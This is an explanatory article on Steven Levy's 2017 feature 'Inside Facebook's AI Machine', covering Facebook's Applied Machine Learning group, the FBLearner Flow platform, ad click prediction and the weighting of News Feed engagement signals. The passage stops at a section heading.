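# Steven Levy's "Inside Facebook's AI Machine" (2017)

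## What Levy reported, and how

"Inside Facebook's AI Machine", a magazine feature by the American technology journalist Steven Levy, appeared on 23 February 2017 in Backchannel, a technology publication now part of WIRED. It profiles Applied Machine Learning (AML), the Facebook group that put machine learning into the company's products, and the group's director, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. (Levy calls him Candela; some other writers call him Quiñonero.) Levy's thesis, taken from Candela, is that Facebook "cannot exist without AI" and therefore needs all its engineers, specialists or not, to build with it.

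Levy had been writing about computers since the early 1980s and published his first book, *Hackers*, in 1984. SC Media's short biography, *Steven Levy*, lists Newsweek and Rolling Stone among his earlier employers and describes him as editor at large at WIRED. He started Backchannel in 2014 with the publishing platform Medium. Condé Nast, which owns WIRED, bought Backchannel in June 2016 but initially left it on Medium. *Backchannel Is Moving to Wired* (Hempel, 2017) announced the move to WIRED's site four months after the Facebook feature, which is why people cite the feature under either Backchannel or WIRED.

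### Machine learning, training data and models

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. An engineer choosing ads this way might write thousands of rules such as "show running shoes to members of running clubs". Machine learning uses examples instead. These examples, called training data, are past cases with recorded outcomes, such as whether a particular person clicked on an ad shown at a particular hour. A training program adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula's outputs fit the recorded outcomes. Engineers can then use the resulting program, called a model, to predict the outcomes of new cases.

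Candela's early work is a fairly simple example. At Microsoft he helped build a program that predicted clicks on search ads. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising in Microsoft's Bing* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes it in full. Each feature of a case (a word in the ad, the search query, the user's location, the time) has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the features present and converts the sum into the probability of a click. After each ad, it raises those weights if the user clicked and lowers them if not, and it changes a weight most when it has seen little evidence about it.

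Nobody has to program facts about people into such a model. Hao (2021) explains in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that if women in the training data clicked more often on ads for yoga leggings, the model will show more of those ads to women. It learns the correlation but not the reason for it. It also gets better only at predicting the outcome the engineers chose to record, which matters a good deal when the method is used outside advertising.

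### From ads to the whole of Facebook

Levy begins with Candela's doubts when Facebook asked him to lead AML. Candela had spent about three years rebuilding the company's ad software around machine learning, in a way that let engineers without training in the field use the tools. The method suits ads because a click is unambiguous and someone pays for it. Candela was not sure it would work in the rest of Facebook, where people share posts with friends and relatives and the value of a post is much less clear, but he took the job.

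Levy treats the spread of machine learning from ads to the whole service as the answer to the doubt. It spread to the News Feed, the list of posts that each user sees in an order chosen by software. The article then turns to the fake-news crisis of November 2016. The success story becomes uncomfortable here because Facebook would also have to rely on machine learning to deal with false stories.

There is good evidence that the techniques spread. At its developer conference in April 2016, Facebook reported that more than 25 percent of its engineers were actively using its AI tools, and that teams were running fifty times as many AI experiments a day as a year earlier. But this doesn't settle what Candela was unsure about. The successes that Higginbotham (2016) reported that same month in *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever* include automatic video captions, which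 raised shares or likes by 15% and viewing time by 40%. Like ad clicks, these measures show that engineers could get users to respond more, but not whether the responses reflect what people value in hearing from their friends.

Levy quotes the thesis from a talk that Candela gave to engineers in New York. This was very probably Machine Learning @Scale, held by Facebook in Manhattan on 2 February 2017, where @Scale (2017) lists him as the first speaker. Facebook counted more than 300 guests. The printed abstract is milder than the line Levy quotes, crediting AI with "the majority of the experiences and interactions" on Facebook. Candela had already used the stronger line with the news site Mashable the previous summer, according to ArnoldIT's *Facebook Acknowledges Major Dependence on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yann LeCun, the neural-network researcher who founded Facebook's AI laboratory,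 was still making the point almost two years after the talk. In CNN's *Facebook's top AI scientist says it's 'dust' without artificial intelligence* (2018), he said that if you took deep learning, the branch of machine learning he had long championed, out of Facebook, the company would be dust.

So Levy was reporting a company line, and he should have questioned it. The claim is hard to believe as a statement about Facebook's past. Hao writes that the company had close to a billion monthly users in March 2012, before Candela arrived and when few large technology firms had invested in machine learning. Facebook had tried machine learning on the News Feed as early as 2006, but Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, told Higginbotham that the attempt was "rudimentary".

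The claim is easier to defend for Facebook as it stood in 2017, because each user had far more posts available than anyone could read. Schroepfer said that even in 2006 Facebook could not have hired enough editors to choose among them. The choosing had to be automatic, and by 2017 the company used trained models to do it. Candela made a weaker argument to Mashable, saying that you would hate using a service that identified you only by a random number and changed the number every five seconds. This shows that a feed has to use some information about its reader, but a list of your friends' latest posts, newest first, does that without a model.

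The first half of the thesis leads to the second only because machine learning experts are scarce. Otherwise, a company could depend entirely on machine learning and leave the work to specialists. In Business Insider's *Facebook wants to teach you about artificial intelligence now*, Candela says, "You can't hire enough people who are machine learning experts in the world." Most product teams must therefore either do without machine learning or get tools that non-experts can use. AML built those tools, in the form of a shared platform for training models.

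### Candela, AML and FAIR

Candela had already seen the value of accurate prediction at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, which he joined after postdoctoral posts in Tübingen and Berlin. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, earned money when users clicked on ads, and it needed to estimate the chance of a click to decide which ads to show. Its managers therefore ran a company-wide contest for the most accurate click predictor that could also handle Bing's traffic. The program that Graepel and colleagues entered tied for first place, then won the next contest outright. By the summer of 2009 it had replaced Bing's old predictor.

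In March 2012 Candela visited a friend at Facebook. According to Hao, he watched a single engineer make a major change to the website that would have involved a lot of red tape at Microsoft, and he signed an offer within a week. Hao adds that machine learning had not yet proved itself on large industrial problems. This seems a little harsh on Candela, whose predictor had already been running on a major search engine for well over two years. He was soon managing a similar ads team at Facebook. Within a year his engineers could build, train and test a new model in one week instead of six to eight, and the News Feed team wanted the same techniques.

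Facebook's executives decided to put serious money into AI and split the work between two groups. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), which LeCun led from the end of 2013, is a laboratory for basic research. One of its interests was getting computers to find categories in raw data without labelled examples, which in 2016 was a long way from any product. AML's job was to get usable techniques into a service with more than a billion users. Candela described it to Higginbotham as something like FAIR's commercialization arm, though not everything FAIR produced was expected to reach a product. In April 2016 FAIR had about 50 researchers and AML about 100 people.

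This arrangement was unusual. At Microsoft, a researcher might work directly with someone on a product team. Candela told Higginbotham that he had wanted a different structure because, when he was at Microsoft, each new algorithm stayed within one team.

Sources disagree about when Candela took charge of AML. Levy gives October 2015. Higginbotham, writing in April 2016, says Facebook formed the group "last September". Hao says Candela was promoted to lead it three months after LeCun's hiring in December 2013, so around March 2014. Hao's date conflicts with *Examples of Machine Learning and Data Science at Facebook* (2014), the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' notice for a talk Candela gave that August, which lists him as still managing Facebook's Advertising Optimization organization. The notice may have used an old biography, so this isn't conclusive. But Higginbotham was writing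 only months after the event and called the group newly created, so autumn 2015 looks like the better date.

If so, Levy's story needs a small adjustment. AML was about seven months old when Facebook announced that a quarter of its engineers were using the tools. Much of the tools' spread probably began before the group had its name, while Candela was still working in ads.

### The visit to Menlo Park

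Levy went to Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, just after the US presidential election of 8 November 2016. He interviewed Candela, LeCun and four other employees: Hussein Mehanna, Rita Aquino, Manohar Paluri and Tommer Leyvand. Levy discloses that a public-relations person sat in on the conversation with Candela, and he notes this person's relief when Candela moved on from fake news to a demonstration of software that redraws photos in the style of famous painters.

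Levy's dating of his visit is off by a day. He places it two days after the election and one day after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, dismissed as "crazy" the idea that fake news on Facebook had helped to elect Donald Trump. Poynter (2016) published a transcript of the remark, which Zuckerberg made on stage at the Techonomy conference, and Fortune (2016) dates it to Thursday 10 November, two days after the election. Levy was therefore in Menlo Park either that day or on the Friday, three days after the vote. The difference matters little, except that if he visited on the Thursday, the people he met may not yet have known how badly the comment would be received.

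Facebook had its own reasons to give Levy access, as it was about to start, or had just started, a public campaign to explain AI as useful and unthreatening. Fortune (2016) covered the campaign in early December. Levy was also an obvious person to invite, because a few months earlier he had published a Backchannel feature on machine learning at Apple, with exclusive access to senior staff. eWEEK asked industry analysts why such a secretive company had agreed to it. Jan Dawson of Jackdaw Research thought Apple wanted to correct the impression that it was behind in AI, and that this was tough to do "short of inviting someone like Steven Levy in".

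Facebook's communications staff arranged Levy's access, which doesn't make his reporting wrong but does bear on which subjects came up. His article raises the subject of misinformation. When Hao profiled Candela for MIT Technology Review four years later, the communications staff again arranged the access, but she writes that her requests to discuss misinformation were "dropped or redirected".

The Facebook feature also repeats a story Levy had told about Google in 2016. In extracts from that piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Jeff Dean, a leader of Google's machine-learning work, estimates that only a few thousand of the company's 25,000 engineers are proficient in machine learning, and says he would like the share to be closer to 100 percent. Candela's ambition for Facebook was much the same, so the call for every engineer to build with AI reflects the industry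 in 2016 more than anything peculiar to Facebook.

Levy interviewed only Facebook employees for the Facebook feature, and quoted no outside researchers, critics of the company or users. By contrast, he quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, in the Google feature, and Jerry Kaplan, who taught the history of AI at Stanford, in the Apple one. Kaplan compared Apple to the National Security Agency for its secrecy.

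Levy could easily have found outsiders with relevant views. Higginbotham had spoken to Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who doubted that one platform could serve a whole company. Moore said almost every large firm falls into the trap of building a general platform, then discovering that each application needs something different. Levy was describing such a platform, and Candela could have answered the objection. Levy might also have asked some users what they thought of software deciding what they see. Higginbotham cites a 2014 MIT study in which 62.5% of participants did not know that Facebook filtered their News Feed at all.

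Scholars have used the piece for its view from inside Facebook. Adrian Mackenzie, a sociologist at Lancaster University who studies how machine learning is changing programming work at the company, cites it in his first note as "a useful sketch" of Facebook's AI developments.

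## A shared platform for training models

Hussein Mehanna, one of the Facebook employees Levy interviewed, complained that the company had lacked a machine-learning platform, meaning shared software with which many teams can train, compare and deploy models. A company can have algorithms, models and a research laboratory without having a platform. An algorithm is a general procedure for fitting a model to examples. A model, such as Candela's predictor of ad clicks at Bing, is the result of running an algorithm on particular data. A research laboratory such as FAIR employs people to find better algorithms. Without a platform, each team writes its own code to fetch data, find machines to train on and put the finished model into a product, repeating work that other teams have already done.

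Levy reports that Candela set out to fix this in three steps, which he called performance, utility and community. The labels are loose, but given what Facebook's engineers published, one plausible reading is that the steps were first to build models that predict accurately, then to put them into products, and then to get engineers to build on one another's work. Levy doesn't name the platform, FBLearner Flow. The name and the technical detail come from Facebook's publications, chiefly an engineering post of May 2016.

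### How FBLearner Flow works

Facebook began rebuilding its machine-learning software from scratch in late 2014, about a year before AML had its name. In the May 2016 post, Facebook explained that its biggest gains in accuracy had often come from quick experiments with a model's inputs and settings rather than from new algorithms. An engineer might need hundreds of attempts to find one improvement. Most existing systems Facebook looked at had no good way to rerun a job with different inputs or track the results.

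In FBLearner Flow, a complete job, such as training and testing a model, is called a workflow. Its steps are called operators, and each runs on a single machine. Data passes between operators through channels, and each channel has a declared type, such as a table with certain columns, a model, or a number. If someone launches a workflow with a table that lacks a required column, Flow stops with an error.

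Flow also uses the types to build the interface, a form listing the inputs that a workflow declares, with menus for choosing data sets and features. An engineer who has never seen the code can fill in the form and start a training run. Flow then stores the run in a searchable index with its inputs and outputs, so anyone at the company can find an old experiment, compare it with others, change one setting and run it again. If progress comes from hundreds of small attempts, this record may be as useful as the training software, because it lets teams avoid repeating each other's failures.

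### A worked example

Facebook's post illustrates this with a common textbook data set, the measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. The workflow predicts a flower's species from the length and width of its petals and sepals. It has four operators and takes two tables as input, one of flowers whose species is known and one of flowers whose species is unknown.

| Operator | What it does | What it needs first |
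|---|---|---|
| Split | Puts a random 80% of the known flowers in a training set and 20% in an evaluation set | Only the table of known flowers |
| Train | Fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements | The training set |
| Compute metrics | Tests the tree on flowers it has not seen | The tree and the evaluation set |
| Predict | Fills in the species of the unknown flowers | The tree and the table of unknown flowers |

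With 150 flowers of known species, the tree is trained on 120 and tested on the other 30. The test measures log loss. For each flower, you take the natural logarithm of the probability the tree gave to the correct species and drop the minus sign, then average the results. A probability of 0.9 for the correct species gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

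The engineer writes the four steps as ordinary-looking Python, which would normally run from top to bottom. Flow instead handles the code in two stages. In the first, it goes through the code without carrying out the steps, and each operator returns a "future", a placeholder for a result that doesn't exist yet. When the code passes the tree's placeholder to the metrics and prediction operators, Flow records that both depend on training. By the end of this stage, Flow has a graph of the dependencies between the steps.

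In the second stage, Flow starts each operator as soon as everything it depends on has finished, and runs it on a slice of a machine with the processors and memory it requires. Training has to wait for the data to be split. Computing the metrics and predicting the unknown species both have to wait for training, but they can then run at the same time because neither uses the other's output.

Suppose the four steps take one, ten, two and three minutes. Running them in order takes 16 minutes, and Flow would take 14. Saving two minutes hardly justifies building a platform. But an engineer who wants to try a hundred trees with different settings has a hundred training steps that don't depend on one another. With enough machines, Flow can run them all at once, in about the time one takes.

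(The sample code has a slip in it. It declares that the workflow will return a mean squared error, which is a measure for predicted numbers, and then returns log loss. Mismatches of this sort are what declared types are supposed to catch.)

### Growth, and two more components

According to the May post, more than 25 percent of Facebook's engineers were using the company's AI platform, FBLearner Flow, in spring 2016. Engineers had trained more than a million models since the start, and the prediction service was making over 6 million predictions a second. Fewer than 150 people had written workflows, and everyone else was running pipelines that this group had built.

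The rate of growth is harder to determine. Facebook counted more than 500,000 workflow runs in April 2016. Facebook's *Building scalable systems to understand content*, published in early February 2017, reports 1.2 million experiments a month, six times as many as a year before. That implies 200,000 a month in early 2016, so use would have had to more than double between February and April of that year. Perhaps it did, or perhaps a "run" and an "experiment" are different things.

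*Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest later description of the platform. By then most of the company's machine-learning training ran through FBLearner, which had become a suite of three tools. Flow still did the training. The Feature Store was a catalogue of ready-made model inputs, called features, that teams could browse and share. It supplied the same features for training and for live prediction. This matters because a model trained on one definition of "recently active" will do badly if the product uses another. The Predictor ran models trained in Flow for users in real time.

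Some of the models needed frequent retraining. According to Hazelwood and colleagues, Facebook retrained its search models hourly, its News Feed models daily and its translation models weekly. For ads, a day-old model was measurably worse than an hour-old one. Nobody could do this by hand across hundreds of services, so a platform is close to a necessity at this scale. The volume of predictions had also grown. Six million a second is about 520 billion a day, and Hazelwood and colleagues give a daily figure in the tens of trillions for some products, though they may have been counting differently.

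### The tools Levy named

Levy's article is mostly about tools built on this platform, several of which deal with pictures. The image tools make good demonstrations but give a slightly misleading idea of how Facebook used its computing capacity. Hazelwood and colleagues stress that computer vision accounted for only a small fraction of the computing. News Feed predictions took about ten times the capacity of Lumos, the main image system.

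Lumos lets engineers with no training in computer vision build a model that recognizes something in photos. Levy describes a demonstration in which the system learned to recognize helicopters while a person corrected its mistakes. According to Facebook's February 2017 post, the user enters search terms, and Lumos retrieves public photos with matching captions and groups the ones that look alike. The user then marks whole groups or single photos as right or wrong, trains a model on the result, and repeats the process until the model is accurate enough. People need to make these corrections because captions are an unreliable guide to what a photo shows. For example, a photo captioned "helicopter" may show the view from one.

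Engineers could also reuse each other's labels. For example, an engineer building a detector for people riding horses needed photos of horses without riders as counterexamples, and could borrow them from the engineer who built the horse detector. By February 2017, dozens of teams had trained and deployed more than 200 models with Lumos, for uses including finding objectionable content and fighting spam.

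Another use was describing photos to blind people. Levy describes a prototype that built on a feature Facebook had launched in April 2016. The original feature recognized about 100 concepts and listed the ones it found, as in "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." For each concept, Facebook required the software to be correct at least 80% of the times it reported it. A list of five concepts that only just met this minimum would be entirely correct about a third of the time if the errors were independent, so the word "may" was justified. In February 2017 Facebook added twelve actions, such as dancing and riding horses, using one-line descriptions that people had written for 130,000 public photos. The next major version, announced in *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021), recognized more than ten times as many concepts.

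Deep Text (Facebook writes it as one word) does for posts and messages what Lumos does for photos. Older software might store "brother" as the number 4598 and "bro" as 986665, which doesn't show a model that the words are related. Facebook's *Introducing DeepText*, from June 2016, describes representing each word as a point in a mathematical space, with similar words close together. "Happy birthday" and "feliz cumpleaños" should also end up close together, so a model can apply what it learns from one language to another. With further training, a model can tell that someone who writes "I need a ride" wants a taxi and someone who writes "I just came out of the taxi" does not. Facebook claimed "near-human accuracy" but gave no figure. Engineers trained Deep Text models with FBLearner Flow and put them into service through the Predictor.

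Levy links Deep Text to Social Recommendations, a feature released in the United States in October 2016. Shaw (2017) makes the same link in *Natural Language Understanding @ Facebook Scale*, a summary of a talk by a Facebook engineering leader. In Facebook's *Made in NY* (2016), the engineers traced the idea to a hackathon in the New York office, but Levy gives a different origin. Their example is a user who asks where to eat in New York and a friend who replies that Manolito's is great for ramen. The software first has to recognize the question as a request for a place, then find the words in the reply that name one. A search engine looks up places called Manolito's and scores each one on factors such as location and past check-ins. If the best match is good enough, a card with the restaurant's details appears under the comment, along with a pin on a map.

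The team got the recommendation feature out quickly by reusing the model behind Facebook's check-ins for much of it, but the model didn't quite fit. People usually check in somewhere near where they are standing, so the model favoured nearby places, but a friend may recommend a restaurant anywhere in the city. A list of check-in options could also have the right place second without much trouble, whereas the first recommendation had to be right. This supports, on a small scale, Andrew Moore's warning that each application turns out to need something different.

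The software that redraws photos in the style of famous painters is the best example of the split between FAIR and AML working as intended. Researchers outside Facebook had published the technique in August 2015, but it was slow and needed powerful servers. Justin Johnson of FAIR had written one of the important papers that followed, and AML had been building Caffe2Go, software for running models on phones. Facebook's *Delivering real-time AI in the palm of your hand* (2016) reports that the engineers made the model 100 times smaller. They cut the number and width of its layers and shrank the image partway through processing, after which the model could handle a frame in under a twentieth of a second on some phones. They used FBLearner Flow to test many settings, though people had to judge which pictures looked good.

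Candela told Levy that it took eight weeks to get this to a public test. In its post of 8 November 2016, Facebook said three months. Both could be right, since the test was already under way when the post appeared.

### Did this democratize AI?

Levy's article describes the spread of these tools as democratized AI, which is fair as far as training models goes. An engineer who couldn't have written a training program in 2013 could launch one from a form in 2016, and a quarter of the engineering team used the tools. Fewer than 150 people had written the workflows that determined what the forms offered, but Facebook let any engineer write a new one and share it company-wide. Instagram's reuse of ranking workflows shows that this sharing extended across products.

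The platform did much less to spread the power to choose what a model should aim at. The clearest evidence comes from Looper, a later platform at Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) for product engineers with no background in machine learning (Markov, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Looper*). More than 90 product teams used it for decisions such as whether to show someone a notification. The software picks the type of model and most of its settings. The product team defines the possible decisions and what counts as success, usually with a stand-in such as clicks or ratings, because the real goal is hard to measure.

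One of Looper's sample configurations ranks items by the predicted chance of a click plus 2 times the natural logarithm of the predicted rating. An item with a 90% chance of a click and a rating of 2 scores 2.29, while an item with a 20% chance and a rating of 4 scores 2.97 and ranks first. If the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 2, the scores are 1.25 and 0.89, and the item more likely to be clicked ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the order depends on the multiplier, which somebody at the company chose or software tuned to improve a measure that somebody at the company chose.

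Markov and colleagues write that accurate proxies for product goals are hard to find, and that feedback from a product's heaviest users doesn't always represent everyone else. They also report that making a good model 1% better at its formal task often brings no lasting gain, while adjusting how the product turns predictions into decisions usually helps. If so, choosing the goal is the more important of the two powers, and the people who use Facebook, whose clicks supply the training data, have no direct part in it.

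For the photo descriptions, though, Facebook gave users some influence over the goal. It studied what blind people found frustrating about social media, then ran surveys and laboratory sessions before deciding what the software should report and in what order. This process was unrelated to how easy the model was to train.

### The platform at Meta since 2021

FBLearner Flow remained in use for some years after Levy's article. A notice for a webinar, TWIML's *The Evolution of Machine Learning Platforms at Facebook*, calls it one of Meta's most widely used platforms, so it was still in heavy use in late 2021 or later. Meta doesn't seem to have announced its retirement, but newer systems have taken over parts of its job or been developed alongside it.

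Looper took the idea of machine learning for non-experts further than Flow had, though its growth may have levelled off. In 2021 it was making 4 to 6 million decisions a second. In *Scalable End to End ML Platforms*, Garrard (2023) reported 3 to 4 million a second for Looper and a companion system together, with about 100 product teams. Markov and colleagues also mention that several internal platforms at Meta compete for users and that a few high-value applications have their own infrastructure teams.

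Meta came to need a way to find machines for training jobs across its data centres worldwide. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler that takes all of Meta's training jobs and decides which region's data centres should run each one. Every team has a quota. A team that exceeds it can still submit jobs, but they run at the lowest priority and MAST interrupts them when a more important job arrives. The platform let many more people train models, but their ability to do so still depends on how much computing power management allots to their team.

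Training jobs have also outgrown the 2016 design, in which each operator ran on one machine. Meta (2025) reports that a typical training job in 2022 used 128 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Large language models raised the number to 4,000 within weeks, all working in step, so one failed chip could halt the whole job. Meta later emptied five data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000 GPUs.

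With jobs this large, it makes sense to train fewer models and get more out of each. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes one central model behind the company's ad recommendations, with trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Previously, hundreds of teams each trained their own models. The organization has also changed, since AML carried research into products, whereas eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models* describes a new applied AI engineering group that builds tools for the people developing Meta's models and sends data and test results back to them.

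Meta has also begun to automate the work of the engineer who fills in the form. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes experiments on ad-ranking models, launches the training jobs, fixes them when they fail and decides what to try next, over days or weeks. People still oversee what Meta calls key strategic decisions. Meta reports that the agent doubled average accuracy across six models, but this is hard to interpret without knowing the measure, since a model that is right more than half the time can't become twice as accurate. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), from a second Meta team, explains that such systems are needed because progress depends on how many rounds of experiments its senior engineers can complete. Facebook had built FBLearner Flow to relieve much the same bottleneck.

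## Ranking ads, feeds and photos by predicted response

Many of the models that engineers trained on Facebook's platform were used for ranking. A model estimates how a user will respond to each candidate ad or post, such as by clicking, liking or commenting. Facebook scores the items from these predicted responses and shows the user the highest-scoring ones first.

What people will click on can differ from what they would say they value, and both can differ from what is good for them. You might click on a headline about a celebrity's secret, then say in a survey that the article was a waste of time. You might also sincerely say that you love diet tips that are making you miserable. Facebook automatically logs enormous numbers of clicks, but it has to ask people what they value, and it can ask about only a tiny fraction of posts. It has no direct record of whether a post was good for its reader.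 So a ranking model learns mostly from clicks and similar responses, even if its designers want it to learn something else.

### Predicting clicks on ads

Levy begins with ads, where a click is close to the company's real goal. Advertisers can bid for clicks and pay only when they get them. In the simplest auction, an ad is worth its bid times the chance of a click. A one-dollar bid with a 2% chance of a click is worth 2 cents each time Facebook shows the ad, and a 50-cent bid with a 5% chance is worth 2.5 cents. If the model predicts 3% instead of 5% for the second ad, Facebook shows the less valuable one.

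*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), which Candela co-wrote, presents a model that estimates the probability that a user will click on an ad. Decision trees turn the raw data into features, and logistic regression uses those features to calculate the probability. At the time, Facebook had over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers.

In a small made-up example, one tree tests whether the user has clicked on this advertiser's ads before and, if so, whether they are on a phone. Its three endpoints are "no", "yes, on a phone" and "yes, on a computer". Another tree tests only whether it is evening, so its two endpoints are "yes" and "no". For someone who has clicked before and is on a phone in the evening, the model records 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 for each endpoint reached, and passes these five numbers on.

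Logistic regression gives each endpoint a weight. It adds the weights of the endpoints reached to a starting value and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If the starting value is −4 and the two weights are 0.8 and 0.3, the total is −2.9 and the chance of a click is about 5%. The starting value alone would give about 2%.

This second stage is much like Candela's old predictor at Bing, which also added up weights. Unlike a plain sum, the tree can capture that being on a phone may matter only for people who have clicked before, because it checks the device only for those people. A real model has many more trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

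The measure of error is normalized entropy (NE):

NE = { −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] } / { −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] }

N is the number of times Facebook showed an ad. For each showing i, yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, pᵢ is the predicted chance of a click, and p is the overall click rate. The numerator is log loss, the same measure as in the iris example, and the denominator is the log loss of a model that always predicts the overall click rate.

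The division is needed because, when clicks are rare, a model can get a low log loss just by predicting the average click rate every time. If 2% of showings lead to clicks, always predicting 2% gives a log loss of 0.098. If half of them do, always predicting 50% gives 0.693. Neither model distinguishes between users, and both have an NE of exactly 1. A lower NE is better. Suppose 100 showings produce two clicks. A model gives ten of the showings an 11% chance and the other ninety a 1% chance, and one click falls in each group. Its log loss is 0.088 and its NE is 0.89.

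The combined model had over 3% less error than trees or logistic regression alone, which at Facebook's size had a significant effect on the whole ad system. Having the right features mattered most, and the best ones described the user's past behaviour or the ad's past performance. Fresher data and better sampling helped only slightly.

### From News Feed to Instagram

The News Feed team could use nearly the same methods. As Hao explains, a model that predicts who will click on an ad can also be trained to predict who will like or share a post, so someone who seems to love dogs sees friends' dog posts higher in their feed.

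An advertiser's bid sets the value of a click on an ad, but posts in the feed, such as family photos, have no bids. Once the model predicts likes, comments and shares separately, someone at Facebook has to decide how many likes a comment is worth.

Instagram, which Facebook owned, still showed photos newest first at the start of 2016, and its leadership worried that people were missing the posts that mattered most to them. Levy reports that Instagram's engineers could "clone that workflow" from News Feed and had a ranked feed within a few months. Candela gave a shorter time in autumn 2017, saying in *How Facebook's Master Algorithm Powers the Social Network* (Mims, 2017) that three or four engineers did the job in less than five weeks.

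The shorter time may cover only the building, and the longer one the rollout too. Either way, the work was quick, and it is the article's best example of what a shared platform can do. But a team that clones a workflow also copies the workflow's goals unless it changes them, and Mims writes that most of what powered Instagram's feed came directly from Facebook's.

### Adding up the predictions

Three Facebook managers explain the scoring in Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*. Their imaginary user, Juan, is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Facebook has to combine these predictions into one score. The general form is a weighted sum:

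score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is the value that Facebook puts on that action.

Some real values are public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the scale for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a "significant" comment, roughly one with at least five different words, 30. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, put the RSVP at 30. They also describe the points as a way to measure the success of a ranking change, so Facebook may not have scored each post with exactly these numbers. It does seem to have used the ratio of reactions to likes in ranking, since Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five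 points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that the algorithm counted a reaction as five likes starting in 2017.

The table uses these values to rank two posts. The probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score if a comment is worth 30 | Score if a comment is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's dog photo | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Friend's post about an election | 5% | 5% | 3% | 1.20 | 0.60 |

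When a comment is worth 30 points, the election post ranks first, even though the user is eight times as likely to like the dog post. As with Looper's multiplier, changing only the weight can change the order. The dog post ranks first when a comment is worth 10 points, and the order flips at 15.

### The weights of 2018

Facebook adopted the 30-point comment as part of a large change to News Feed. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, January 2018) announced that ranking would prioritize posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz show that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

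Facebook worked out the first set of weights in just over a month. According to Metz, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Facebook therefore multiplied the points by a number for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The election post's score would fall from 1.20 to 0.57 if the comments on it came from strangers.

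The surveys were a real attempt to find out what people value, but Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. So a comment counted for a lot partly because getting comments makes people post again, which benefits Facebook whether or not the conversation was any good. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys didn't seem to cover the content of the posts or comments. I think this is the more serious gap, because a furious argument and a kind message can both be five words long.

 

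Facebook kept adjusting the weights amid complaints that they rewarded outrage. It cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. An internal document from July 2020 describes asking communications staff whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". By August 2021, Hagey and Horwitz report, the company was also testing less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

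### How a new model gets accepted

Weights and models both have to pass a test before Facebook uses them for everyone. Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for News Feed from 2016 to 2018, described the process to Hao. A team trains a model on FBLearner and tries it on a small share of users, then compares their likes, comments, shares and other engagement with everyone else's. If engagement falls too far, the team discards the model. Otherwise Facebook deploys it and keeps monitoring engagement. Every few days, Gade's engineers got an alert that some measure was down, and they had to find out why and whether a model needed retraining.

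Facebook therefore used engagement both as the thing most ranking models learned to predict and as the test they had to pass. It applied the same test to models with quite different aims, such as catching posts that break its rules. Even a model that perfectly predicted what people value could be rejected at this stage if people clicked less.

Something like this happened in 2020, when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive posts, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health topics. In a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change. But she also wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was the total of the points described above.

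Facebook did look at other evidence. Schroepfer told Higginbotham in 2016 that the company used focus groups and direct feedback, and broke its data down so that averages didn't hide small groups of users. Facebook also went ahead with the 2018 change although Zuckerberg expected some measures of engagement to fall, so a predicted loss didn't always stop a change.

Small tests also miss things, and a short one can't show how people will feel about a feed after a year of using it. Facebook tried three strengths of the 2018 weights on a subset of users before launch. Metz reports that by April it had found the change was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India, and by the end of September it was using a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that the new measure no longer helped to increase visits.

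### The best mix of posts

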